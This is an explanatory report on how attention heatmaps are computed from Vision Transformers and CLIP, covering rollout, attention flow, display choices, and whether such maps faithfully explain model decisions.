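# Attention maps as explanations in Vision Transformers, CLIP and DALL-E

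## What is an attention map, and what must an explanation show?

An attention map is a heatmap of a transformer's attention weights, laid over the picture that the transformer is processing. A transformer is a neural network that treats its input as a list of pieces and lets each piece draw information from the others. The attention weights set how much each piece draws from each of the others. In a typical example, a classifier labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog", and the attention map shows the dog in red and the grass in blue. Most viewers conclude that the classifier gave that label because of the dog.

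Published descriptions of attention maps differ in what they claim the maps show. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) says of its classifier that "the model attends to image regions that are semantically relevant for classification", which describes where the attention weights are large. The caption of a public web demo, *ViT Image Classification with Attention Visualization* by maomao88, makes a stronger claim about what produced the answer, saying that the map shows "which image regions contributed most to the classification". *GeoSEAN* (2026), which presents a system that guesses which Southeast Asian country a photograph comes from, is more careful. It interprets its heatmaps as spatial emphasis inside the image encoder and explicitly says they do not show which regions led to a particular country. Which of these interpretations the attention weights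 support depends on how the model computes them and what it does with them afterwards.

This report discusses three models. The Vision Transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, takes an image and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest score. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), takes an image and a text and outputs one number for how well they match. A user can turn it into a classifier by giving it several captions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picking the best match. DALL-E, which Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), generates a picture from a caption. It produces the picture as a sequence of 1,024 codes, which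 a separate decoder turns into pixels.

### From picture to tokens

A transformer takes a list of vectors as input, so the Vision Transformer first cuts the image into patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 squares gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix converts these into a vector of fixed length, 768 in ViT-Base and 1,024 in ViT-Large. This vector is called a token, a term from language models, where it usually means a word or a piece of one.

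Attention does not depend on the order of the list, so the model adds to each token a learned vector that marks its position. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left these vectors out, accuracy in a test with five labelled examples per class fell from 64.2 to 61.4 percent. Whoever draws a heatmap must therefore arrange the tokens back into a grid. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, warn that this reshaping is only for display and does not imply that the transformer represents space internally. The warning is correct about the format of the data, but the model does learn some of the layout in training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that patches in the same row or column end up with similar position vectors.

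The model also adds a class token (CLS) to the list, which corresponds to no part of the image. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers. The classification head, a small final network that computes the class scores, uses only the class token's final state. The patches' final states go unused, as Purdue University's *Notebook 4*, a teaching text on the architecture, points out. The patches can therefore affect the answer only through the class token, which is why the usual attention map shows the weights that this token gives to the patches. Using a class token is a convention, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues got similar accuracy by averaging the patch tokens instead, once they had adjusted the learning rate. A model built that way has no class token whose attention could be mapped.

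### What one attention head computes

Tokens exchange information in attention heads, whose standard form comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. In a library, the query would be a search term, the key the catalogue entry it has to match, and the value the contents of the book. Training adjusts the three matrices so that the exchange of information lowers the model's error, and the resulting queries and keys, unlike search terms, need not correspond to anything a person could put into words.

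With all queries stacked as the rows of a matrix $Q$, all keys in $K$ and all values in $V$, the head computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, a measure of how well the two match. Softmax then turns each row of matches into positive shares that add up to 1. Those shares are the attention weights.

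Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a picture has only two patches, one of dog and one of grass, so that the list holds three tokens. Let the class token's query have a dot product of 16 with the dog patch's key, 8 with the grass patch's key and 0 with its own. With $d = 64$, dividing by $\sqrt{d} = 8$ gives 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises $e$ to each of these powers and divides by the total, which yields weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for the class token is then

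$$0.67\,v_{\text{dog}} + 0.24\,v_{\text{grass}} + 0.09\,v_{\text{cls}}$$

Without the division by 8, the dog patch would have received 0.9997 of the attention. Dot products tend to grow with $d$, and Vaswani and colleagues introduced the scaling because they suspected that such lopsided weights leave the network almost no gradient to learn from. The contrast between red and blue on a heatmap therefore depends partly on a constant chosen to make training work.

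For a real image, the table of weights has 197 rows and 197 columns, and the class token's row supplies the 196 numbers that become the heatmap. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) describes this row as showing where the class token "looks". Each head in each layer produces its own class-token row, so one photograph produces 144 rows in ViT-Base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and 384 in ViT-Large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Every published map is made by selecting from these rows or combining them.

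### The rest of the layer

The heads of a layer work in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer then places their outputs side by side (12 heads with 64 numbers each make 768 again) and multiplies the result by a learned output matrix, which mixes the heads together. It adds this product to the vector that the token had before. The path that carries the old vector forward unchanged is the residual connection, and because of it a token keeps its earlier content unless a later layer cancels it. For the class token the whole attention step comes to

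$$z'_{\text{cls}} = z_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{h}\sum_{j} a_{hj}\,v_{hj}W_h$$

Here $z_{\text{cls}}$ is the old vector, $a_{hj}$ is the weight that the class token gives to token $j$ in head $h$, $v_{hj}$ is that token's value vector in head $h$, and $W_h$ is head $h$'s slice of the output matrix. A heatmap of raw attention shows only $a_{hj}$, either for one head or averaged over all heads.

The feed-forward network follows the attention step and consists of two learned matrices with a nonlinear function between them. It processes each token separately and in the same way. In ViT-Base, it expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies the nonlinear function, reduces the result to 768 numbers and adds them to the token. This step moves no information between tokens, so no attention map can show it, although it holds about two thirds of the transformer layer's parameters (roughly 4.7 million,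 against 2.4 million for attention).

The next layer repeats the procedure on the updated tokens. By then, each patch token also contains information from other tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, and that most heads do so in the second half of the network. A bright square on a late-layer map therefore marks a position in the list of tokens, but doesn't show what information the model stores there.

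Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested how closely a patch token's content matches the pixels at its position. They applied each model's classification head to its patch tokens, in most classifiers those of the next-to-last layer, as if each were the class token. They then compared the correct class's score on the object with its score on the background. In one ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches), the object's patches scored higher on average in 98.4 percent of images. In DeiT-S/16, a smaller Vision Transformer with a different training recipe, they did so in only 1.4 percent, so by this measure the evidence for the correct class was usually stronger in the background. Both models classify accurately. The experiment didn't test attention weights directly, but it weakens the case for treating a late patch token as a stand-in for the pixels at its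 position.

### What an attribution claims

Someone who reads the red dog as the reason for the answer is treating the map as a feature attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026) define feature attribution in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* as dividing the credit for a single prediction among the input features, with a number for each. For images, the features are pixels or patches, and the claim has the form "this region contributed this much to this output".

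Suppose a classifier gives the photograph a "dog" score of 9 and a plain grey image a score of 1. Many attribution methods require the contributions to add up to the difference, here 8. The dog's head might receive +5, its body +4 and the lawn −1, because grass made "dog" slightly less likely. Each contribution is a positive or negative amount that applies to a specific output (the score for "dog", not for "tennis ball") and is measured against a point of comparison (the grey image).

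Raw attention weights have none of these properties. They add up to 1 whether the "dog" score is 9 or 0.9. They are never negative, so a patch that counted against "dog" can look as bright on the map as one that counted in favour. They are also the same for every class, because the model computes them before the classification head produces any class score. Anyone who treats the map as an attribution therefore assumes that a patch's share of attention is proportional to its contribution to the output.

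An added assumption does not by itself disqualify an explanation. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An attribution also does not necessarily identify a cause. Most attribution methods can show whether removing the dog from the photograph would lower the score only under further conditions, which users rarely check. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the same point about attention: inspecting the weights without changing anything in the model cannot establish what caused the output.

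### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can persuade people even if it doesn't describe the model accurately. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers often confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

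An experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) supplies a heatmap that is faithful but looks wrong. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Their explanation for a husky misread as a wolf picked out the snow. As an account of how to recognise a wolf that is absurd, yet it describes this classifier correctly. (The network was not a transformer and the heatmap did not come from attention, so the case illustrates the distinction and no more.)

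For the same classifier and photograph, a heatmap that highlighted the husky's face would look far more sensible, but it would be false. Such maps are easy to produce. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later user test with huskies and wolves in which the experimenters gave a control group a saliency map that did not depend on the classifier. A map of that kind may well highlight the animal, since animals tend to stand out from their surroundings, but it carries no information about the model.

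The snow example is complicated by the fact that the people who saw the explanation believed it. All 27 were graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing the explanations, 12 of them named snow as a possible feature, and afterwards 25 did. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Plausibility therefore depends on the audience and what it already suspects, so measuring it requires human data. *There is More to Attention* (2025), a study of attention maps in Vision Transformers, uses records of where people look in a picture and scores faithfulness separately.

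Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither human judgment nor user performance can measure faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches how the model works, because if they knew how it worked they would not need the explanation. User performance can improve even when the explanation is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to rely on it, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model decided. Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do real damage when the explanation carries legal weight. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend along with the supposed reasons for it, reasons that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind.

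By these definitions, the red dog on the lawn is a plausible explanation, but it may or may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input, rather than simply whether it is faithful. They expect every method to fail on some input, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information.

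## How is an attention heatmap made from a Vision Transformer?

For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, ViT-B/16 computes a 197 × 197 table of attention weights for each head in each layer. The 144 tables contain about 5.6 million weights, but the heatmap displays only 196 numbers. Whoever draws it has to decide which weights to use, how to combine them and how to turn the result into colours, and each decision can change which part of the photograph stands out.

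### Getting the weights out of the model

The model uses the attention weights only to mix the value vectors, and much current software never stores them. Plain code computes the whole table, applies softmax and multiplies the result by the values. "Fused" code does the same computation in small blocks and keeps only the output. Holding the full table in memory slows a model down, according to *Attention backends*, a page in the documentation of Hugging Face's widely used model library. The table also grows with the square of the number of tokens. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Google's image and text model Gemma 3, the image encoder receives 4,096 patches. One head's table then has 16.8 million weights, three times as many as all 144 tables of ViT-B/16 together.

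Someone who loads a standard Vision Transformer may therefore find no attention weights to read. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer*, which includes a ready-made ViT-B/16, every layer calls its attention module with `need_weights=False`. The reference page for the fused function, PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, lists only the attention output as a return value. After updating timm, a library of image models, a GitHub user found that the softmax step they had been reading the weights from was missing from the list of accessible steps. Switching off fused attention before creating the model solved the problem.

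Even software that returns the attention weights may have already combined them. According to PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention*, the module averages the weights over all heads unless the user sets another option. With this default, the user gets 12 tables instead of 144 and cannot see where the heads differed.

### From one row to a picture

Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, publish working code for the remaining steps. For one head in the last layer of ViT-B/16, the procedure is as follows:

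1. Take the class token's row of the table, which has 197 weights that add up to 1.
2. Drop the weight that the class token gives to itself, which leaves 196.
3. Arrange these in 14 rows of 14, in the order in which the model cut the patches.
4. Enlarge the grid to 224 × 224 pixels.
5. Rescale the numbers so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. Plotting software often does this without being asked.
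6. Translate the numbers into colours and blend them with the photograph.

The second step discards information about how much of the class token's attention went to the patches. If the class token's weight on itself is 0.9 in some head, all the patches together receive 0.1. After rescaling, the map looks the same as if the patches had shared a total of 1 in the same proportions, so a viewer cannot tell that this head drew very little from the picture.

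Enlarging the grid turns 196 numbers into 50,176 pixels. Facebook's *visualize attention*, a script for DINO (a Vision Transformer trained without labels and known for its object-shaped maps), repeats each weight across its patch, so the map shows visible squares. Other programs interpolate between neighbouring patches, which produces soft outlines that can seem to follow the dog's back, although the model computed nothing finer than a patch. A finer map requires smaller patches or a larger picture. Facebook's script uses both by default, with 8-pixel patches and a 480 × 480-pixel picture, which gives 60 rows of 60 weights.

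The map also has to cover the part of the photograph that the model received. Gosthipaty and Paul's code resizes each picture to 256 × 256 pixels and passes only the central 224 × 224 to the model. Their function for single heads correctly draws the map on this cropped picture, but their function for attention rollout (explained below) stretches the map over the original picture. Near the edges, this shifts the colours by up to 6 percent of the picture's width, almost the width of one patch.

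The last step, combining the map with the photograph, can also hide parts of the scene. A common style tints the photograph red where attention is high and leaves the rest unchanged. Gosthipaty and Paul's rollout display instead multiplies the photograph by the map, so areas with little attention turn nearly black. The viewer sees the dog but can't see what else in the scene could have influenced the answer.

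### Models without a class token

The recipe starts from the class token's row, which does not exist in models that classify the average of the final patch tokens. In such a model, the attention step of the last layer contributes to the average, for one head and before the output matrix,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_{ij}\,v_j=\sum_j \bar a_j\,v_j,\qquad \bar a_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_{ij}$$

where $N$ is the number of patches and $a_{ij}$ is the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$. The closest equivalent of the class-token row is therefore $\bar a_j$, the average weight that patch $j$ receives from all patches. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves for Small and Limited Data Vision* (2026) draws the same contrast: a class token requires only its own attention distribution, while average pooling combines the attention of every token.

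SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, ends with an extra attention step in which a learned vector, called the probe, gathers information from the final patch tokens. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) substitutes the probe for the class token and uses the probe's attention weights on the patches in its attention-based explanation.

A general-purpose tool can read the wrong row without warning the user. The *Attention Map Visualizer for timm Models*, a public demo on Hugging Face, always reads the first token's row. In a model without a class token, the first token is the top-left patch, so the demo would show what that patch attends to. Only comments in the code mark this case as unfinished.

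### Choices that change the picture

The DINO script draws attention maps for only the last layer, one per head. The demo on Hugging Face draws a map for every layer and lets the user merge the heads by taking their mean, maximum, minimum, or mean divided by standard deviation.

Taking the mean across heads can rank two patches differently from taking the maximum. Suppose patch A receives a weight of 0.02 in all 12 heads, while patch B receives 0.12 in one head and almost nothing in the other 11. The mean ranks A higher (0.02 to 0.01), but the maximum ranks B higher (0.12 to 0.02). Like the mean, the minimum ranks A higher, because a patch's minimum is high only if every head attends to it. None of these rules accounts for how much each head matters for the answer.

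A threshold turns the heatmap into a mask with a sharp border. Facebook's script has an option that adds patches to the mask, starting with the most attended, until they hold a chosen share of the attention on the picture, such as 60 percent. The mask is therefore smaller when the attention is more concentrated. If the 40 most attended patches are on the dog and hold that share, the mask covers only those 40. If the head spreads its attention evenly, the mask covers about 118 of the 196 patches, or 60 percent of the photograph.

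Ordinary colour scaling removes that information. With 196 patches, attention spread evenly gives each patch a weight of about 0.0051. The table below lists the lowest weight, the highest, and one halfway between them for two invented maps, one almost even and one strongly concentrated.

| Map | Weights | Rescaled from 0 to 1 | Divided by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | 0.0050, 0.0051, 0.0052 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.96, 0.98, 1 |
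| Concentrated | 0.0010, 0.0255, 0.0500 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.02, 0.51, 1 |

The most attended patch receives 4 percent more attention than the least attended in the nearly flat map, and 50 times as much in the concentrated one. Rescaling each map from 0 to 1 gives both the same colours, so the flat map appears to highlight a region just as clearly. The demo on Hugging Face rescales its single-layer maps this way. Dividing by the largest weight, as Gosthipaty and Paul do in their rollout code, preserves the ratios, so the flat map still looks flat.

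The same problem arises between heads, because Facebook's script saves each head's map with its own colour scale. A head that spreads its attention almost evenly across patches can produce a map with as much contrast as one that puts half its attention on the dog's face. A common scale for all heads, or a colour bar showing the actual weights, would make the difference visible.

The person drawing the map also chooses the model. Gosthipaty and Paul demonstrate single-head heatmaps on DINO because, they say, it produces better ones. This is harmless in a tutorial, but it means that the first examples newcomers see tend to be chosen from the models whose maps look most convincing.

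### Tracing attention back to the input

By the last layer, the patch tokens have already exchanged information, so a bright square at the dog's ear on that layer's map may reflect information from elsewhere in the picture. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two methods that trace the attention weights down through all the layers to the input. They developed these methods on language models, where the pieces of input are words. The first method is attention rollout.

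Let $X_l$ be the tokens entering layer $l$, stacked as rows, and let $W_l$ be that layer's table of attention weights, averaged over heads. If each token passed on its own vector unchanged when another token attended to it, and if the layer had no feed-forward network, the residual connection would give

$$X_{l+1}=X_l+W_lX_l=(W_l+I)X_l$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents the residual connection. Each row of $W_l$ adds up to 1 and so does each row of $I$, so the rows of the sum add up to 2. Halving restores shares that add up to 1:

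$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I$$

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the tables of successive layers multiply. For a model with $L$ layers, rollout computes

$$\tilde A=A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

The same steps as before then turn the class token's row of $\tilde A$ into a heatmap. Its entries are positive and add up to 1, like those of raw attention, and they don't depend on which class is being explained.

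Abnar and Zuidema also describe the product as a sum over paths. A path starts at the class token after the last layer, goes down through one token per layer, and ends at a patch of the input. Its weight is the product of the shares at each step. If the class token takes half its content from a token that took a fifth of its content from the dog's ear, that path contributes 0.1. Rollout adds up all the paths that end at the same patch. ViT-B/16 has about $1.7\times10^{25}$ paths to each patch, because each of the 11 intermediate stages has 197 tokens, but matrix multiplication sums them without listing them.

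### A worked case with three tokens

A model with two layers, a class token (CLS) and two patches, p1 and p2, is small enough to calculate by hand. Let the attention weights in the first layer be

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.1&0.1&0.8\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

with rows and columns in the order CLS, p1, p2. In the second layer, the class token's row is $(0.2,\;0.7,\;0.1)$. A raw attention map of the second layer favours p1 over p2 by 7 to 1.

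The first layer makes this less impressive. The second row of $W_1$ shows that p1 gave 0.8 of its attention to p2, so the token at p1's position carries information from p2 by the time the class token attends to it. Adding the identity and halving gives

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.60&0.30&0.10\\0.05&0.55&0.40\\0.05&0.05&0.90\end{pmatrix}$$

and turns the class token's second-layer row into $(0.60,\;0.35,\;0.05)$. Multiplying this row by $A_1$ yields the rollout values:

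$$\text{p1}:\;0.60\times0.30+0.35\times0.55+0.05\times0.05=0.375$$

$$\text{p2}:\;0.60\times0.10+0.35\times0.40+0.05\times0.90=0.245$$

The remaining 0.38 goes to the class token's own starting vector. Rollout still ranks p1 first, but p1's lead has shrunk from 7:1 to about 3:2.

Without the identity term, multiplying the original row $(0.2,\;0.7,\;0.1)$ by $W_1$ gives 0.20 for p1 and 0.68 for p2, which reverses their order. This happens because most of the class token's attention went to p1's position, which would contain mostly p2 without a residual connection.

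The answer therefore depends on how much of its earlier content each token keeps, and rollout fixes this at one half for every token in every layer. If attention supplied a share $\alpha$ of each new token and the residual connection supplied the rest, the two patches would receive

$$\text{p1}:\;1.3\,\alpha(1-\alpha)+0.20\,\alpha^2,\qquad \text{p2}:\;0.3\,\alpha(1-\alpha)+0.68\,\alpha^2$$

These are equal at $\alpha\approx0.68$, so p1 ranks above p2 only when $\alpha$ is smaller than that. In a real model, the balance can vary across layers and tokens. It depends on the size and direction of the vectors that the attention step adds to each token, which attention weights don't include. A ranking that changes when $\alpha$ moves from 0.5 to 0.7 is therefore weak evidence about which patch mattered.

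### What rollout assumes

The derivation makes other simplifications besides weighting attention and the residual connection equally. It treats a token's content as a mixture of inputs in proportion to the attention weights, as if every token passed on the same amount and kind of information. It also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward network, which can transform a token's content in ways that no mixture describes. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that they make many simplifying assumptions and advise caution in interpreting the results.

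Averaging the heads is a further simplification, and they explain why it is hard to avoid. Following one head through all the layers would imply that the heads never exchange information, whereas each layer mixes their outputs. For anyone who wants to study head $k$ in layer $i$, they suggest keeping that head separate in its own layer only and combining the heads in all the layers below:

$$\tilde A_{i,k}=A_{i,k}\,\bar A_{i-1}\cdots\bar A_1$$

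where the bar marks a table that combines all heads. The result is a separate map for the head, but its tracing below layer $i$ relies on the same averaging as the ordinary method.

Abnar and Zuidema designed both of their methods for models in which every token can attend to every other, as in a Vision Transformer. Models that generate text usually let a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first tokens then receive more attention simply because all later tokens can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout would preserve this bias unless one first corrects for how many tokens each position can attend to.

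Public implementations of attention rollout differ, so two heatmaps with that label can show different things even when they come from the same model and photograph. Gosthipaty and Paul's code follows the formula. The demo on Hugging Face first sets the lowest 90 percent of each layer's merged weights to zero, unless the user changes this with a slider. For ViT-B/16, this leaves about 3,900 of the 38,809 weights, or 20 per row on average. The rows then have unequal totals. A later step is meant to correct this, but it divides each column by the total of the row with the same number, so the rows generally still do not add up to 1.

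Mehri (2024) points out in *SkipPLUS* that rollout's multiplication step can combine the layers of any method that assigns a score to each pair of tokens, not just attention weights. A researcher can therefore replace $W_l$ with scores that take more of the model into account and keep the rest of the procedure.

### Attention flow

The second method, attention flow, treats the attention tables as a network of pipes. The entry of $A_l$ for two tokens is the capacity of the pipe between them, with the identity term again included. A patch's score is the most that can flow from the class token at the top to that patch at the bottom if no pipe carries more than its capacity and every junction passes on exactly what it receives. This is a maximum flow problem, which standard algorithms can solve.

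In the three-token case, three routes lead to p1. The route through the class token's own intermediate state has a capacity of 0.60 on the first step and 0.30 on the second, so it can carry 0.30. The routes through p1 and p2 can carry 0.35 and 0.05, for a total of 0.70. For p2, the corresponding amounts are 0.10, 0.35 and 0.05, for a total of 0.50. As with rollout, p1 ranks above p2, but the ratio of 1.4 to 1 is slightly more even.

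Attention rollout multiplies the weights along a path, so a path through four connections of weight 0.5 contributes only 0.0625. Attention flow treats each weight as a capacity and limits the path to the smallest one, so the same path can carry 0.5. Paths that share a connection must also share its capacity, so their individual limits cannot be added up in a deeper network. The results can add up to more than 1 because attention flow is computed separately for each patch, so they are not shares of a total. Each result is how much could have reached the class token from that patch under the capacity limits, whereas rollout estimates how much did.

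Attention flow also takes much more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema say the computation grows in proportion to $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow, with $d$ layers and $n$ tokens. For ViT-B/16, that is about 470,000 for rollout and the square of that, about 217 billion, for flow. These figures describe growth and can't be converted into seconds, but they make flow unattractive for images, which have far more patches than a short sentence has words.

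### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a task where it is clear what a model should rely on. The model reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb has to agree with "key", not "cabinets". They trained a small transformer with a class token and 6 layers of 8 heads each, and it answered correctly 96 percent of the time.

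They then needed an independent measure of how much each word mattered. For this they replaced the words one at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. This is an ablation test, in which one removes part of the input and observes the effect. For 2,000 test sentences, they compared the ranking of the words by this measure with the ranking by the class token's attention. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The averages for each layer were:

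| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the final layer, which people usually use for their maps, raw attention had a correlation of 0.29 with the importance of the words, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. This large improvement over raw attention supports the concern that late attention weights refer to tokens whose content has become mixed. In the third and fourth layers, the correlation for raw attention was slightly negative.

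As the first row shows, raw attention in layer 1 had a correlation of 0.69, about as high as rollout and flow reached after all six layers. In layer 1, each token still corresponds to a single word, so no tracing is needed. For this model and task, plotting the first layer would have given nearly the same ranking. This may not work elsewhere, since a deeper model may do its most important processing in later layers. The correlations are also averages, and results varied widely between sentences. In the final layer, the standard deviation was 0.39 for raw attention, 0.24 for rollout and 0.22 for flow.

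A second comparison used input gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's vector changes slightly. The gap in the final layer was smaller, with scores of 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer scored 0.53, almost the same as rollout in the final layer. How much rollout improves on raw attention therefore depends considerably on how importance is measured.

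The improvement nearly vanished on a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema repeated the gradient comparison on 100 examples with DistilBERT, a pretrained language model adjusted to judge whether a text is positive or negative. The final-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with standard deviations of about 0.2. They describe all three correlations as very low and the two new methods as slightly better, but that ranking is uncertain with so few examples and so much variation. The low correlations matter more, because they mean that none of the three methods closely matched the gradients' estimates of importance. Abnar and Zuidema report no ablation scores for this model, so it is unclear whether the methods would have done better on that test.

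Their individual examples are also mixed. In a sentence beginning "the article on NNP large systems" (NNP stands for a proper noun), the model correctly predicted a singular verb. Rollout and flow gave high weights to the subject, "article", but also to "systems", a distracting plural noun. Both maps could thus highlight the relevant words without showing which one supported the answer and which one counted against it. In another test, the language model BERT had to fill in "his" or "her" in "Mary convinced John of ... love". Flow agreed with the model's preference, while raw attention and rollout did not. Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable than rollout, whose patterns are sharper but not more accurate.

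### Rollout on images

Within months, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout to make the attention maps in their Vision Transformer paper. They applied it to ViT-L/16, averaging the weights over the 16 heads in each layer and then multiplying the 24 tables. In their short description of the procedure, they cite Abnar and Zuidema but do not mention the identity term, which determines which patch ranks first in the three-token case. Readers who want to reproduce the maps have to check the code to see whether the term was included.

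Dosovitskiy and colleagues' statement that the model attends to regions "semantically relevant for classification" refers to these maps, which combine all the layers, so the evidence for it does not extend to a map of the last layer alone. That evidence is a set of selected examples in the main text and a random selection in the appendix, which helps guard against showing only the best maps. But they judged the maps by eye and did not cover up the highlighted regions to see whether the classification changed, as Abnar and Zuidema had done with words.

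Researchers still often judge these maps by eye. Gosthipaty and Paul compared rollout maps from several Vision Transformers and found that DeiT's map picked out the object best. They thought this was probably because DeiT was trained on altered pictures to make it more robust. The better map could mean that DeiT relies more on the object than the other models do, or only that its attention weights happen to produce a tidier picture.

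*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* used attention maps from Gemma 3's image encoder to help people label what the model's internal features respond to. The maps were sometimes hard to read and failed to locate the relevant region, which limited their value for labelling. Computing them for 28,000 images took about two hours on a single GPU, and storing them took about 2 terabytes.

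## What can attention maps show in CLIP, which reads images and text separately?

CLIP consists of two transformers that exchange no information until both have finished. The image encoder, usually a Vision Transformer, turns the picture into one vector, and the text encoder turns the caption into another vector of the same length. CLIP's output is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, write as

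$$S=\frac{F_I\cdot F_T}{\lVert F_I\rVert\,\lVert F_T\rVert}$$

CLIP's image encoder produces the image vector $F_I$ by applying a learned projection to the final state of its class token. The text encoder produces the text vector $F_T$ in the same way from a token that marks the end of the text. Radford and colleagues trained the two encoders on 400 million image-text pairs so that matching pairs score higher than mismatched ones. Words and image patches never attend to each other, so no attention weight in CLIP links the caption to the picture.

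### One photograph, two captions

Suppose a user compares a photograph of a dog and a cat with the captions "a dog" and "a cat". The image encoder processes the photograph without using either caption, so its attention weights are the same for both. Any heatmap that uses only those weights, whether raw attention or rollout, is also the same.

Such a map can fail to show which patches match a caption. Suppose the class token gives weights of 0.5 to a dog patch, 0.3 to a cat patch and 0.2 to a wall patch, and their value vectors, after projection, are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Ignoring the rest of the encoder, the image vector is $(0.5,\,0.3)$. If the text vectors for "a dog" and "a cat" are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the cosine similarities are 0.86 and 0.51. Each match comes entirely from the patch showing the animal named in the caption, but the attention map is brightest on the dog for both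 captions. It also shows the wall two thirds as bright as the cat, although the wall contributes to neither match.

What the map lacks is the dot product of each patch's value vector with the text vector.

Test results show the same limitation. In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) made heatmaps for the class that CLIP predicted and again for the correct class, then erased each picture gradually, starting with the least highlighted parts. A good map should preserve CLIP's accuracy for as long as possible. Raw attention scored 46.97 both times because the two maps were identical. Their own method, which takes the caption into account, scored 50.24 with the predicted class and 52.27 with the correct class.

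### Heatmaps over words

A heatmap over the caption has the same limitation in reverse, because the text encoder's attention weights do not depend on the image. For example, the map for "a dog is playing with a frisbee" stays the same even if the photograph shows an empty beach.

CLIP's text encoder, like most models that generate text, uses a causal mask to stop tokens from attending to later ones. The mask sets the attention scores for later tokens to minus infinity before softmax, which makes their weights zero. The end-of-text token comes after all the words, so it can attend to the whole caption, and its row of weights is therefore the one to plot.

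The mask affects how to interpret a highlighted word. In "a black dog", the token for "dog" can take in information from the token for "black", but not the reverse. A late-layer highlight on "dog" may therefore reflect the colour as well as the animal.

The mask also causes the bias towards early tokens that Abnar and Zuidema warned about, and in CLIP the first token only marks the start of the text. Suppose a caption contains only the word "dog" between the start and end markers, and every token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to. After two layers, rollout attributes 0.32 of the end marker's content to the start marker, 0.24 to "dog" and 0.44 to the end marker itself. After 12 layers, the start marker's share is 0.94 and that of "dog" is 0.05. Trained heads can add to this imbalance, since many transformers learn to put much of their attention on the first token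 whatever the text. Dropping the markers before rescaling hides it, as dropping the class token's own weight does in an image map.

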